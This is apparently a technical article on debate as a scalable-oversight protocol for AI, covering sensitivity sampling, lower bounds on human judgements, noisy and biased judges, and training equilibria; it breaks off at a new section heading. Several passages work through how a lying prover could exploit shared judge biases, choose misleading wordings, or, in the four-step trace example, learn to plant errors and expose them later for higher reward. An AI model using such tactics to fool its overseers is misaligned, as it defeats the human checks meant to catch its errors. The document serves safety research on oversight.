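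| Method, for $q = 99$, $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$ | Leaves checked |
|---|---|
| Every leaf in the tree | about 9.5 billion |
| 1,024 debates, which catch a lie at least 63% of the time | 1,024 |
| 4,714 debates, which catch a lie at least 99% of the time | 4,714 |

In general, Li and colleagues show that with on the order of $\rho^d \log n$ debates, the chance of missing a lie shrinks as a power of the question's length $n$. They note that raising the cap $\rho$ admits more delicate arguments but increases the computation needed to verify each answer.

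Even 4,714 human judgements is a lot for one question. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one, but Li and colleagues point out that its running time would still grow with $q^d$. One could combine the two methods by having the opponent play out the 4,714 debates using its own predictions of the judge's answers, and showing a person only a leaf where the opponent expects the prover to be wrong. This would save human time but, like doubly-efficient debate, would depend on how well the opponent predicts human judgement.

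### Why fewer questions are not enough

Li and colleagues also prove that, if the judge is a black box, no cleverer way of choosing questions can do much better on the same argument. To make the result as strong as possible, they merge the judge and an honest opponent into a single checker. The checker sees the entire tree from the start, chooses each question in light of the earlier answers and may talk to the prover as much as it likes. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at the correct answers. A checker who wants the right verdict with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ then has to ask

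$$m \geq (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

questions about leaves.

The eight-step trace shows why. Suppose a checker asks about only two steps, chosen in any way, possibly at random. When all eight steps are correct, its chances of asking about each step add up to at most 2, so there is some step it asks about at most a quarter of the time. If only that step is made wrong, the checker can't notice any difference until it asks about that step. So if it accepts the correct trace 90% of the time, it must accept the faulty one at least 65% of the time.

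Changing one leaf doesn't overturn a vote, so the general proof uses a set of leaves that together overturn the result and that the checker is unlikely to ask about. Let $a_s$ be the probability that the checker asks about leaf $s$. These probabilities add up to at most $m$. Let $R$ be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree, viewed as one function of its leaves. This means we can assign weights to sensitive blocks so that the weights add up to $R$ and the blocks containing any given leaf have total weight at most 1. If we draw a block with probability proportional to its weight, it contains any given leaf with probability at most $1/R$. The sum of $a_s$ over the leaves in the drawn block is therefore at most $m/R$ on average, so for at least one block $H$ the sum is at most $m/R$.

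The proof then introduces a second judge who gives the opposite answers on $H$ and the same answers everywhere else. This flips the correct verdict at the top, but the checker queries a leaf in $H$ with probability at most $m/R$, and otherwise it receives the same answers from both judges. Its probability of accepting therefore differs by at most $m/R$ between the two judges, although it should accept with one and reject with the other.

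It remains to show that $R$ is at least $\rho^d$. The proof starts with a sensitive set of top-level subclaims that receives at most $1/\rho$ of the checker's attention. It repeats this within each of these subclaims, using a sensitive set that receives at most $1/\rho$ of the attention spent there, and so on down to the leaves. After $d$ levels, the chosen leaves receive at most $1/\rho^d$ of the total attention. For a tree of votes with 66 of 99 in favour at every level, the exact sensitivity is $\tfrac{66}{17}$ per split, or about 882 over five levels. A checker who may be wrong 10% of the time must therefore ask at least 706 questions.

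Query complexity theorists already knew much of this. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, studied how such measures change when the outputs of some functions become the inputs of another, as they do in a tree. Li and colleagues note that this work yields the same lower bound when the leaves are independent. The 2013 work also shows why the blocks need fractional weights. A vote with 66 in favour contains only three separate blocks, but two levels of such votes contain 11, more than $3 \times 3$. For two levels, the fractional measure is exactly $\big(\tfrac{66}{17}\big)^2$, or about 15. Earlier papers had overlooked that ordinary block sensitivity behaves differently, and Gilmer and colleagues corrected them. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016) recounts that Gilmer's group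 and Tal independently showed that the fractional measure equals randomized certificate complexity up to a constant factor. This is roughly the number of bits that a randomized checker must read to verify an untrusted proof.

The lower bound assumes that all leaf questions are distinct, because an AND over copies of one question has high sensitivity but can be settled by answering that question once. The bound also applies only to a particular argument, although Li and colleagues' introduction states it for any protocol on the question itself. For example, the claim that 91 is prime can rest on an AND of eight divisions, and the bound assumes that the error could be in any of them. Fermat's test refutes the claim without finding the faulty division, because whether one number divides another isn't a black box.

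### Arguments in which every part must hold

For an AND over $q$ true subclaims, the sensitivity is $q$, so $\rho^d$ equals $q^d$, the number of leaves. The opponent draws each subclaim equally often, which amounts to picking a leaf at random. By the lower bound, a checker that may be wrong 10% of the time has to ask about at least seven of the eight steps in the trace. For a trace of a million steps, it has to ask about at least 800,000. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of questions here, and no other method can reduce it much as long as each step needs a separate human judgement.

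Many real arguments mix the two kinds of step. The claim that most papers support an assumption is a vote, but the claim that a single paper's analysis is correct may depend on 20 steps that all have to hold. With a cap of 4 at every level, the prover could not submit the second claim at all. But the proof also works with a different cap for each level, and the chance of catching a lie is then at least 1 divided by the product of the caps. For a vote of 66 to 33 followed by an AND over 20 steps, the product is $\tfrac{66}{17} \times 20$, or about 78, compared with 1,980 leaves, and the entire saving comes from the vote.

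The number of debates needed also depends on which answer the prover gives. A prover who says a pull request is broken needs to name only one faulty function and one faulty step in it. The sensitivity is then 1 at every split, so the opponent always draws the part the prover named, and a prover who makes a false accusation loses every time. A prover who says the code works has to defend every function. Confirming a "yes" may take as many debates as the tree has leaves, while one debate can confirm a "no" for the same code and tree.

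### Spot checks without a second debater

The opponent in this protocol solves a linear program and draws a random number, both of which an ordinary program could do. As Li and colleagues remark, the opponent needs to understand only the structure of the argument. An opponent who recognises a fabricated paper can still pick it directly, because an honest prover wins whatever the opponent picks. If the opponent recognises nothing, the random draw guarantees a minimum chance of catching the lie.

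Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. In their setting, a single prover convinces a verifier of the result of a computation that sometimes consults a human or a database. They assume the computation is robust, meaning that changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers it receives doesn't change its result. The verifier then needs to check only about $1/\varepsilon$ answers, up to factors that depend on the version of the protocol. They also cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such proof system works for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all, as it does for an AND.

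Spot checks alone are not enough when later questions depend on earlier answers. The verifier can ask a person whether an answer is right, but it also has to know that the question would have come up in the computation. Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover send a checksum, a short summary of all its questions and answers, before the verifier chooses what to inspect. Li and colleagues instead use the aggregator's check on each split to keep the questions relevant.

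This notion of robustness treats all the answers alike. In the five-level tree of votes, overturning the result requires changing at least $17^5$ of the $99^5$ leaves, so checking a uniformly random leaf exposes a minimal lie about once in 6,700 tries. Sampling by sensitivity exposes it once in 882, because it never picks leaves that could not have helped the prover. The protocol of Chen and colleagues also needs an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas a prover in debate can build its argument as it goes. But their work suggests that soundness doesn't require the second debater when the computation is fixed and robust.

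### What changes from prover-estimator debate

The July 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness only on average over many questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote there that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Four of its six authors then wrote the paper on sampling by sensitivity, which doesn't use one. Both protocols depend on chance, but the estimator's probabilities in prover-estimator debate can be accurate on average and badly wrong on a particular question, whereas a random draw in sampling by sensitivity has the same chance of hitting a false subclaim whichever question is debated.

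The difference matters most when one answer is important enough to debate repeatedly. Suppose a four-step trace has an error in step 1, and the estimator considers the four steps equally suspect. The prover can take every debate to step 4, say that the estimate of 75% is too low and earn 0.25 each time, so repeating the debate doesn't help. If the opponent instead samples the subclaims by sensitivity, each debate reaches step 1 with probability 1/4, and 16 debates reach it at least once with probability 99%.

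| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness holds | on average over questions | on every question |
| An honest prover with a suitable argument | earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average | wins every debate |
| The opponent has to | estimate all combinations of answers | solve a linear program at each split |
| Debates needed for a useful signal | about $\rho^d$ | about $\rho^d$ |

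The opponent also has far less work to do for the votes that motivated the theory. With 99 papers, the estimator in the soundness theorem would have to be impossibly large, whereas the weights for a vote come from a short formula. But for an arbitrary aggregator, the linear program can have a separate constraint for almost all $2^q$ combinations of subclaims, so solving it may take exponential time too. Li and colleagues assume a simple aggregator, and the protocol needs one whose sensitivity the opponent can compute.

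The new protocol requires the same stability as before, so it doesn't extend debate to more delicate arguments, and an honest prover must still know the answers to its own subclaims. The training signal from a single debate is also about as weak as before. If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, the guaranteed difference between an honest prover's average reward and a liar's is $1/\rho^d$, or about 0.001 for $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. For the false argument that a 2,048-bit number is prime, the difference is $2^{-1024}$, which is too small to detect the lie in any feasible number of debates.

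## What must be true of the human judge

The soundness proofs all end at a leaf, where the judge answers one question correctly and a lying prover loses. In the formal models the judge can't be wrong, because the judge's answers define what is correct. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about the 2023 results, limits its main claim to AI computations that people could judge correctly by answering enough questions about them. Real people disagree about some questions, and nearly all of them answer other questions incorrectly. Theorists can deal with the disagreement, but the shared mistakes are much harder to handle.

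### Judges who disagree

Suppose three people in four would say that a study on caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) model such disagreement as a stochastic oracle, which answers each question "yes" with a fixed probability, independently each time. A leaf then has a probability instead of a single correct answer. In their example, the prover leaves the study out of its review and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it flawed. If the opponent disputes this, the protocol puts the question to many raters, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, whether or not the study is actually flawed.

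The correct answer to the whole question also depends on a probability. Let $M$ be the procedure that consults raters to check a proposed solution $w$ to a question $x$. The correct answer is "yes" if $M$ accepts some $w$ with probability above 2/3, and "no" if it accepts every $w$ with probability below 1/3. If the highest acceptance probability is from 1/3 to 2/3, the question has no correct answer and the theorem doesn't apply.

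Under this definition, the "correct" answer to a true claim can be no. Suppose all 99 functions in a pull request are correct, and a reviewer recognises a correct function 98% of the time. If $M$ asks one reviewer about each function and accepts the code only if every reviewer says yes, it accepts with probability $0.98^{99}$, or about 14%, so the "correct" answer is no. With reviewers who are right 99% of the time, the probability is 37% and there is no correct answer. If $M$ instead takes the majority of five reviewers on each function, it accepts the code more than 99% of the time, even with the 98% reviewers. Developers therefore have to make the checking procedure itself robust to reviewers' errors before any debate takes place.

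### How small misstatements add up

Raters can't expose a prover who says 75% when the truth is 74.99%. But a long argument has many steps, and a prover who shades every probability slightly could change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require $M$ to be $K$-Lipschitz. This means that for every question $x$ and every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

$$\Big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x) = 1] - \Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x) = 1]\Big| < K \cdot \max_z \Big|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z) = 1] - \Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z) = 1]\Big|.$$

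If each answer's probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability that $M$ accepts changes by less than $K\delta$. The number $K$ resembles $\rho$, but $\rho$ also allows for errors that occur together, whereas the stochastic oracle's answers are independent.

With one reviewer for each of the 99 functions, raising every reviewer's accuracy from 98% to 100% raises the chance of acceptance from 14% to 100%, so $K$ is at least 43. With five reviewers per function, $K$ falls below 8.

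Theorem 7.2 of the 2023 paper then guarantees that an honest prover with a suitable solution wins with probability at least 3/5 when the correct answer is yes. When it is no, an honest opponent keeps any prover's chance of winning to at most 2/5. The gap is narrow because the debate follows a random run of $M$, which may itself reach the wrong result up to a third of the time. The proof bounds a liar's chances by adding

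$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{150} + \tfrac{1}{25} + \tfrac{1}{50} = \tfrac{2}{5}.$$

The term 1/150 accounts for misstatements too small for the opponent to act on, and the last two terms account for unlucky samples of answers. The majority verdict of about 130 debates would be right 99% of the time.

The debate needs on the order of $K^2$ human answers, because that is how many it takes to measure a share to within $1/K$. For an argument of $T$ steps, $K$ can be as large as about $T$, and the debate then needs more human answers than a review of every step. The debate saves effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

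Even for small $K$, the protocol requires an impractical number of answers. With $K = 1$, its stated constants require about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A tighter calculation would reduce this, but still to more than a million, because the protocol tests for differences of about a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem shows that debate can work in principle despite noise, but not that it can work with a practical number of raters.

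### Mistakes that all the judges share

More judges don't help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose a claim rests on nine leaves, eight of them true. The ninth is false, but it quotes official documentation for the wrong version of a library, and every judge trusts official documentation.

| Claim | Result with correct answers (8 yes, 1 no) | Result with the judges' answers (9 yes) |
|---|---|---|
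| All nine functions work (AND) | no | yes |
| Most of nine sources support the assumption (majority) | yes | yes |

Under the AND, the false claim wins every debate, because the judge sides with the prover even when the opponent knows where the error is and leads the debate straight to the ninth leaf. The vote still gives the right verdict despite this one mistake. But a bias usually affects every leaf with a certain feature, and the prover writes the leaves. If the prover can quote irrelevant documentation in all nine, judges will accept the vote even when only three of the sources support the assumption.

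Charlie Steiner raised a sharper version of this problem in a comment under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. He imagined judges who rate negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. The estimator could try to predict the judges' answers instead of the truth. But biased answers may be inconsistent with each other, so the prover can force the estimator to contradict either the judges or itself.

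For example, "one participant in ten abandoned the study" and "nine participants in ten completed the study" state the same fact, but Steiner's judges would reject the first and accept the second. Suppose the estimator gives a 90% probability to the claim that the drop-out rate was 10%. The prover objects that this is too high and reduces the claim to the "abandoned" wording. If the estimator predicts that the judges will answer "no", it contradicts its own 90%. If it stays at 90%, it loses at the leaf, where the judges do answer "no". Had it started at 10%, the prover would have chosen the "completed" wording. The prover can do this because it knows the estimate for a claim before it splits that claim. Formally, one of the two rewordings is an invalid decomposition, since the judges' answers count as correct, but any reader would accept both. The protocol of Li and colleagues has no estimates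 to contradict, but its prover also writes the subclaims, so it can still choose wordings that suit the judges' bias.

In his reply to Steiner, Irving described debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation in which people would otherwise answer every leaf question. He gave two conditions for safety. The full computation has to be safe even when slightly disturbed, and training by debate has to produce the result of that computation or of a slightly disturbed version. A systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, and then reproducing it faithfully through debate doesn't help. Irving called this a big issue and gave the example of AI safety research, which many organisations plan to automate under this kind of oversight, although people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

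*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that the problem will grow with training, because optimisation removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and concentrates the rest where reviewers are least likely to look. Existing experiments may also make human judges seem more reliable than they will be. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols had appeared to succeed, and found that the evaluators knew things the models didn't. This advantage probably contributed to the success, and it shrinks as models improve.

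None of the protocols' rules supply a judge without shared biases. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists "good human input" as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes moving part of this burden from the judge to the protocol. He starts with a checking procedure that would be safe if people made no errors or only random ones. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

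Under his rule, the opponent chooses a classifier $R$ that marks some questions with a 1. Whenever the debate would put a marked question to the judge, the opponent may write the answer itself. It may mark only a small share of the questions, measured by some distribution $\mu$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[R(x) = 1] \leq \varepsilon.$$

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when its argument would survive errors on any such share of questions.

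In a vote among 99 papers, where $\mu$ gives each paper equal weight and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the opponent can change nine answers. A majority is 50 papers.

| Papers that deserve to count | Papers the judge accepts | Left after nine changes | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 66 | 57 | wins |
| 45 | 53 | 44 | loses |
| 53 | 53 | 44 | loses |

In the second row, the judge wrongly accepts eight papers that share a hidden mistake. The opponent doesn't have to know which eight, because changing any nine accepted papers is enough. The third row shows the drawback: an honest prover with a narrow but real majority also loses. An honest prover defending an AND over 99 true subclaims always loses.

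The opponent can't write down the classifier, because it has to give a verdict on every question that might come up in the debate. Irving adapts cross-examination to get around this. At the start of the debate, the protocol takes a snapshot of the opponent, which he names Cliff, and queries Cliff on whether to mark each question as it comes up. It resets Cliff after every answer so that Cliff can't adapt to the course of the debate. It also tests Cliff on questions drawn from $\mu$ to make sure Cliff doesn't mark too many.

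Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Building the classifier gradually as the debate moves down the tree might help, but Irving didn't know how to do it, because different branches can contain overlapping questions. He was also unsure how much of the guarantee still holds when debaters have limited computing power, since they can then mark only errors they can describe efficiently.

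### Which questions the judge has to get right

The assumption about $\varepsilon$ means little until someone chooses $\mu$. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with those that trained debaters produce at the leaves. Suppose people misread questions with three negations, which make up 1% of ordinary questions. If debaters learn to end most debates on such questions, judges who answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly will be wrong in most debates.

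Measuring $\varepsilon$ against ordinary questions also gives the opponent too much power. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop. The answers that bear on any one program are a tiny share of all the answers, so the opponent could rewrite every one of them. The vote among papers has the same problem. If $\mu$ covers a million ordinary questions equally and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the opponent may mark 10,000 of them, which is more than enough for all 99 papers, so no honest prover could win. This assumes the opponent chooses the classifier after seeing the original question, as it does in the version with Cliff.

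Measuring $\varepsilon$ on the questions that come up in the debate solves this problem, and developers can collect those questions by running trained debaters. But this requires the much stronger assumption that people are accurate on questions a debater chose in order to mislead them.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time. He also suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". Comparing judges with expert teams can reveal mistakes that care and expertise remove, but not mistakes the experts share. Tuning $\varepsilon$ for progress shows how much protection is possible before progress stops, but gives no evidence about how often judges are wrong.

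Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, but those mistakes are fairly random. Manipulation can produce errors in a chosen direction, so a debater has reason to aim only for those.

### What a leaf question must contain

An unbiased judge can still give the wrong answer if the question leaves something out. In the written-trace protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the question comes with its "relevant coordinates", the earlier bits that the disputed step reads. A program's code determines which bits are relevant, but someone has to decide what is relevant in a contract.

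Suppose a debate about a lease ends with the question "does clause 9 give the tenant at least thirty days to leave?" Clause 9 says only that the tenant must leave "within the notice period". A judge who sees nothing else may assume that this means a month. The question has to contain everything that affects the answer:

| What the judge needs | In the lease |
|---|---|
| The exact text in dispute | clause 9 |
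| Definitions and earlier results it relies on | clause 2, which sets the notice period at 20 working days |
| Conventions for counting or interpreting | working days exclude weekends and public holidays |
| The standard for a "yes" | thirty calendar days, whatever the time of year |

With this information the judge can see that the tenant normally has only 28 days.

The question should quote the lease directly, because a debater's paraphrase could slip in a conclusion. Accurate quotations can still mislead the judge. For example, clause 14 might let the landlord shorten the notice period. An opponent who knows this can cite clause 14, and the judge then reads one more clause. If neither debater has noticed it, the prover's case rests on the claim that nothing else in the lease changes clause 9. That claim is too large for a leaf because it covers the whole document. The prover would have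 to split it into one subclaim for each remaining clause, joined by AND, which is the least stable kind of argument.

Adding context also has drawbacks. In the 2023 protocol, the verifier's running time grows in proportion to the length of the question put to the judge. Each extra passage also gives the debaters another chance to influence the judge. The theory requires a fixed answer to each complete question, but the same question with different surrounding text counts as a different question, so the two answers need not agree. Rules that settle in advance which passages accompany a question would limit this influence, but they would sometimes leave out the passage that matters.

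### Why protocols don't look inside the judge

A single prover with no opponent can convince an efficient checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. The method depends on rewriting the problem as arithmetic. It replaces "$x$ AND $y$" with $xy$, and "$x$ OR $y$" with $1 - (1-x)(1-y)$. These formulas give the usual results when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, but they are also defined for other numbers. At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, they give 6 and $-1$.

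The extra values make lies easy to detect. A single false step in the original problem might have affected only one case in a million, but two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree at no more than 100 points. If a prover misstates such a polynomial, a checker who picks one of a million points at random finds a disagreement at least 99.99% of the time.

This works only if the checker can calculate with every part of the problem. A human judge can say whether a contract clause is reasonable, but can't supply the extra values the checker needs for letters encoded as twos and threes instead of zeros and ones, because no such clause exists. A proof relativizes if it still works when all parties can consult an arbitrary black box. Chen and colleagues cite the UK AISI alignment team's view that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Debate relativizes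 because the prover and opponent narrow their dispute to one ordinary question, which the judge answers.

Treating the judge as a black box also limits what debate can achieve, because the lower bound on the number of leaf questions applies only to black-box judges. Li and colleagues write that using the classical techniques would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgement, which they find implausible. Developers could read the code of a neural network trained to imitate the judge, but a proof about that network would establish only what the network answers. They would still need to know how often a person would disagree with it.

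### One prover and a robust computation

Chen and colleagues keep the black box but replace the second debater with spot checks on a robust computation, one that tolerates changes to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judge's answers. Their most efficient protocol of this kind has three steps.

1. The prover runs the computation and sends a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the complete list of questions and answers.
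2. It proves, without sending the list, that the list matches the fingerprint and that the computation asks exactly these questions and returns "yes" when it receives these answers.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the judge.

The proof in step 2 can use classical techniques because the list now supplies the judge's answers, leaving an ordinary computation with no black box in it. Step 3 checks the answers themselves. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are false, the chance that every sampled answer is correct is at most

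$$(1 - \varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \leq e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the verifier asks 200 questions, however long the computation is. This version is secure only against provers with too little computing power to find a second list with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against unlimited provers, but these need more rounds of interaction and more work from the verifier.

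Without an opponent, soundness depends on robustness. Suppose only 49 of 99 papers support an assumption, and the prover falsely counts one more to reach a majority of 50. If the verifier wrongly believes that 16 errors would not change the result, it checks 13 papers and finds the false one only 13% of the time. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, the same prover loses immediately because the opponent can see that a vote of 50 to 49 is too sensitive. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input of a given length, including those where the true answer is no, so somebody has to establish robustness before relying on the protocol.

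They consider the assumption natural for human judgement, since a result that a few human errors could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest making the judgement more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with independent mistakes but not with a bias that all the raters share. Biased answers also count towards the number of errors the computation can tolerate. If it can tolerate 16 wrong answers and the judge's bias causes six, the result may change once the prover falsifies more than ten others, so the verifier has to sample more answers to catch the prover.

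The other protocol replaces the robustness assumption with the assumption that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial $G$ that encodes all the questions and another, $F$, that encodes the answers. If every answer is correct, then $\mathcal{O}(G(u)) = F(u)$ at every point $u$. The verifier checks this equation at one random point, using one oracle query. Even one false answer makes the two sides different polynomials, which disagree at almost every point, so the method can catch a single error in a long AND.

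A database can meet this requirement. A database with the entries 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 corresponds to the polynomial $x + y - 2xy$. Anyone who has the entries can calculate the polynomial's value at any other point. At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, for example, it is $-7$. (The actual protocol uses a finite number system.) Doing the same for a human judge would require the judge's answers to all possible questions of a given length. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

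## What the theorems say about trained debaters

Even with a perfect judge, a soundness theorem guarantees only that the opponent has a reply that keeps a lying prover's reward low. The opponent has to learn this reply in training, and may have to learn a new one whenever the prover changes. How hard this is depends partly on the kind of equilibrium the protocol has.

### One reply for every prover, or a reply to each

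Suppose the prover writes two functions and claims that the code works. The prover can write both correctly, or save effort by leaving a bug in one of them. The opponent picks one function, and the judge checks it. The table gives the prover's chance of winning.

| Prover's strategy | Opponent always picks the first function | Opponent always picks the second | Opponent picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
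| Write correct code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave a bug in the first function | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Leave a bug in the second function | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Writing correct code is a dominant strategy for the prover, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent always picks the first function, the prover also wins every time with a bug in the second. The prover therefore has a reason to prefer correct code only if the opponent might pick the buggy function.

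In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it before replying. If the prover leads and always leaves a bug in the first function, or always in the second, the opponent always picks the function with the bug. The prover now wins 0% of the time with either bug, so it again does best to write correct code. However, no single column of the table has 0% for both bugs, so the opponent must change its reply whenever the prover moves the bug.

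Prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness only in this leader-follower sense, because its proof constructs the estimator after fixing the prover's strategy. In sampling by sensitivity, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage and say that such equilibria are much easier to train for in practice.

The table supports this for an honest prover with a suitable argument. For the opponent, picking at random is not "dominant" in the usual sense, at least in a single debate. Against a prover who always leaves the bug in the first function, picking that function wins every time, while a random pick wins only half the time. The random pick does have a guarantee against every prover, since no liar in the table wins more than 50% against it, and repeating the debate strengthens this guarantee. This still helps with training, because an ordinary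 program can make the random picks, so developers could train the prover alone against an opponent that never changes.

In prover-estimator debate, both sides have to learn. If the estimator learns too slowly, the prover can move its errors back and forth between long and short functions, exploiting outdated estimates each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against an estimator whose replies are close to the best possible.

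### Right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions

Theorem 6.2 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues turns the two bounds of Theorem 6.1 into a statement about how often the prover is right. It has five premises:

1. Every question has a proof of its correct answer, whether yes or no, that a program can check in polynomial time by consulting the judge. The check splits into a tree of depth $d$ and width $q$.
2. On all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, a single strategy available to the prover gives the right answer, the right answers to all subclaims and the right pieces of one proof.
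3. On all but the same fraction of questions, the decomposition is $\rho$-stable.
4. The estimator can be any circuit up to the size in Theorem 6.1, with $\eta = \varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and can consult the prover's strategies.
5. The debaters have reached an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. The estimator could gain at most $\alpha$ by replying differently to this prover, and the prover could gain at most $\alpha$ by switching strategy, given how the estimator would then reply. Here $\alpha$ is less than $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$.

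The theorem then guarantees that

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 - 5\varepsilon,$$

where $A(x)$ is the prover's answer, $L(x)$ the correct one and $\mu$ the distribution of questions.

To see where the 5 comes from, multiply all payoffs by $\rho^{d+1}$, so that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1. Premises 2 and 3 fail on a few questions, which lowers an honest prover's average to about $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be the share of questions that the actual prover gets wrong. By the soundness bound, some estimator holds this prover to $1 - \gamma + \varepsilon$. The actual estimator may be slightly worse, which adds at most another $\varepsilon$. Switching to honesty can't gain the prover more than $\varepsilon$, so

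$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) - (1 - \gamma + 2\varepsilon) < \varepsilon, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \gamma < 5\varepsilon.$$

The premises are much stricter than the conclusion. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the prover is right on more than 95% of questions, but this requires that suitable arguments be missing on no more than about one question in 1.6 million. The limit is this strict because an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/16,384 of a point per question and can lose a full point from a mistake at the leaf, so even rare mistakes cancel the guaranteed gain. Both debaters must also come within about 0.0000006 of their best possible average payoff, in a game whose last round has a stake of 1.

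### Can developers read success off the payoff?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. They write that the payoff will fall below a known threshold if the models can't break their arguments into stable subclaims they know how to answer. In the four-step trace from the section on prover-estimator debate, where $\rho = 2$ and $d = 2$, that threshold is 0.125.

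An honest prover with suitable arguments earns at least the threshold payoff of 0.125 against any estimator, so a prover that earns less is either not honest or not using suitable arguments. Its answers may still be correct, for example if it defends them with unstable arguments.

A payoff at the threshold is less informative, because a prover can reach it even when all its answers are wrong. Suppose every trace contains an error, the prover always claims that the trace is correct, and the estimator always gives this claim a probability of 100%. The prover earns 0.125 from its opening answer and nothing from later rounds, where it always says "about right". Its average payoff is exactly what an honest prover would earn from an accurate estimator.

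This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the gullible estimator is far from its best reply. It loses 0.125 on every question and would lose nothing if it answered 0%. The payoff therefore shows success only if developers have separate evidence that the estimator is good. They could get some evidence by freezing the prover and training the estimator further, a test that UK AISI suggests for a related purpose in its safety case sketch. In this example, the prover's payoff would drop to zero once the estimator learned to answer 0%. If the payoff holds steady, the estimator may be close to its best reply, or the training method may have failed to improve it.

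Measuring the payoff also takes many debates. In the four-step game with a hidden error, where the prover gains 0.25 or loses 0.75 on a bet at the leaf, about 1,200 debates are needed to reduce the standard error of the average payoff to a tenth of the threshold. The threshold shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ with each further level, while the stake at the leaf stays the same.

### When the prover knows more than the estimator

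Irving's requirement that the two debaters have the same heuristics came up in the comments under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. A commenter, Gurkenglas, replied that there were probably good reasons to assume the prover can't hide a flaw, but that the assumption didn't seem to be stated anywhere. Irving conceded that they had worked with the assumption for so many years that they had failed to spell it out. He wrote that any such result needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", where A is the prover and B is the estimator.

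In the soundness theorem, this assumption is that the estimator has access to the prover's strategy. If the prover knows that step 4 is wrong, it will steer the debate there and claim that the estimator's probability for that step is too high. An estimator that can run the prover in advance can discover this behavior and lower its probability for step 4, so the prover's choices reveal what it knows.

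Training both debaters from the same model doesn't give the estimator this access. A model that has deliberately put a bug into a function knows where the bug is, but a copy that hasn't seen the model write the code may not. Letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context, as Irving suggested, provides this access only if the relevant knowledge appears in them.

A stronger prover probably knows things the estimator doesn't, and the four-step trace shows how much this can distort incentives. In that trace, a prover that knew the location of the hidden error earned 0.75 by exposing it, six times the honest payoff of 0.125. Training would teach such a prover to make mistakes on purpose, deny them at the start and expose them at the end.

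The theorem still covers a strong prover if the estimator can run that prover as a subroutine. It doesn't cover a debate in which developers pair a strong prover with an older, weaker model because they trust it more.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, knowing where the flaw is doesn't help the prover, because it can't predict which subclaim the opponent will draw. A stronger prover may still be better at finding questions that the judge gets wrong, or invalid decompositions that the aggregator accepts.

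### Where soundness fits in a safety case

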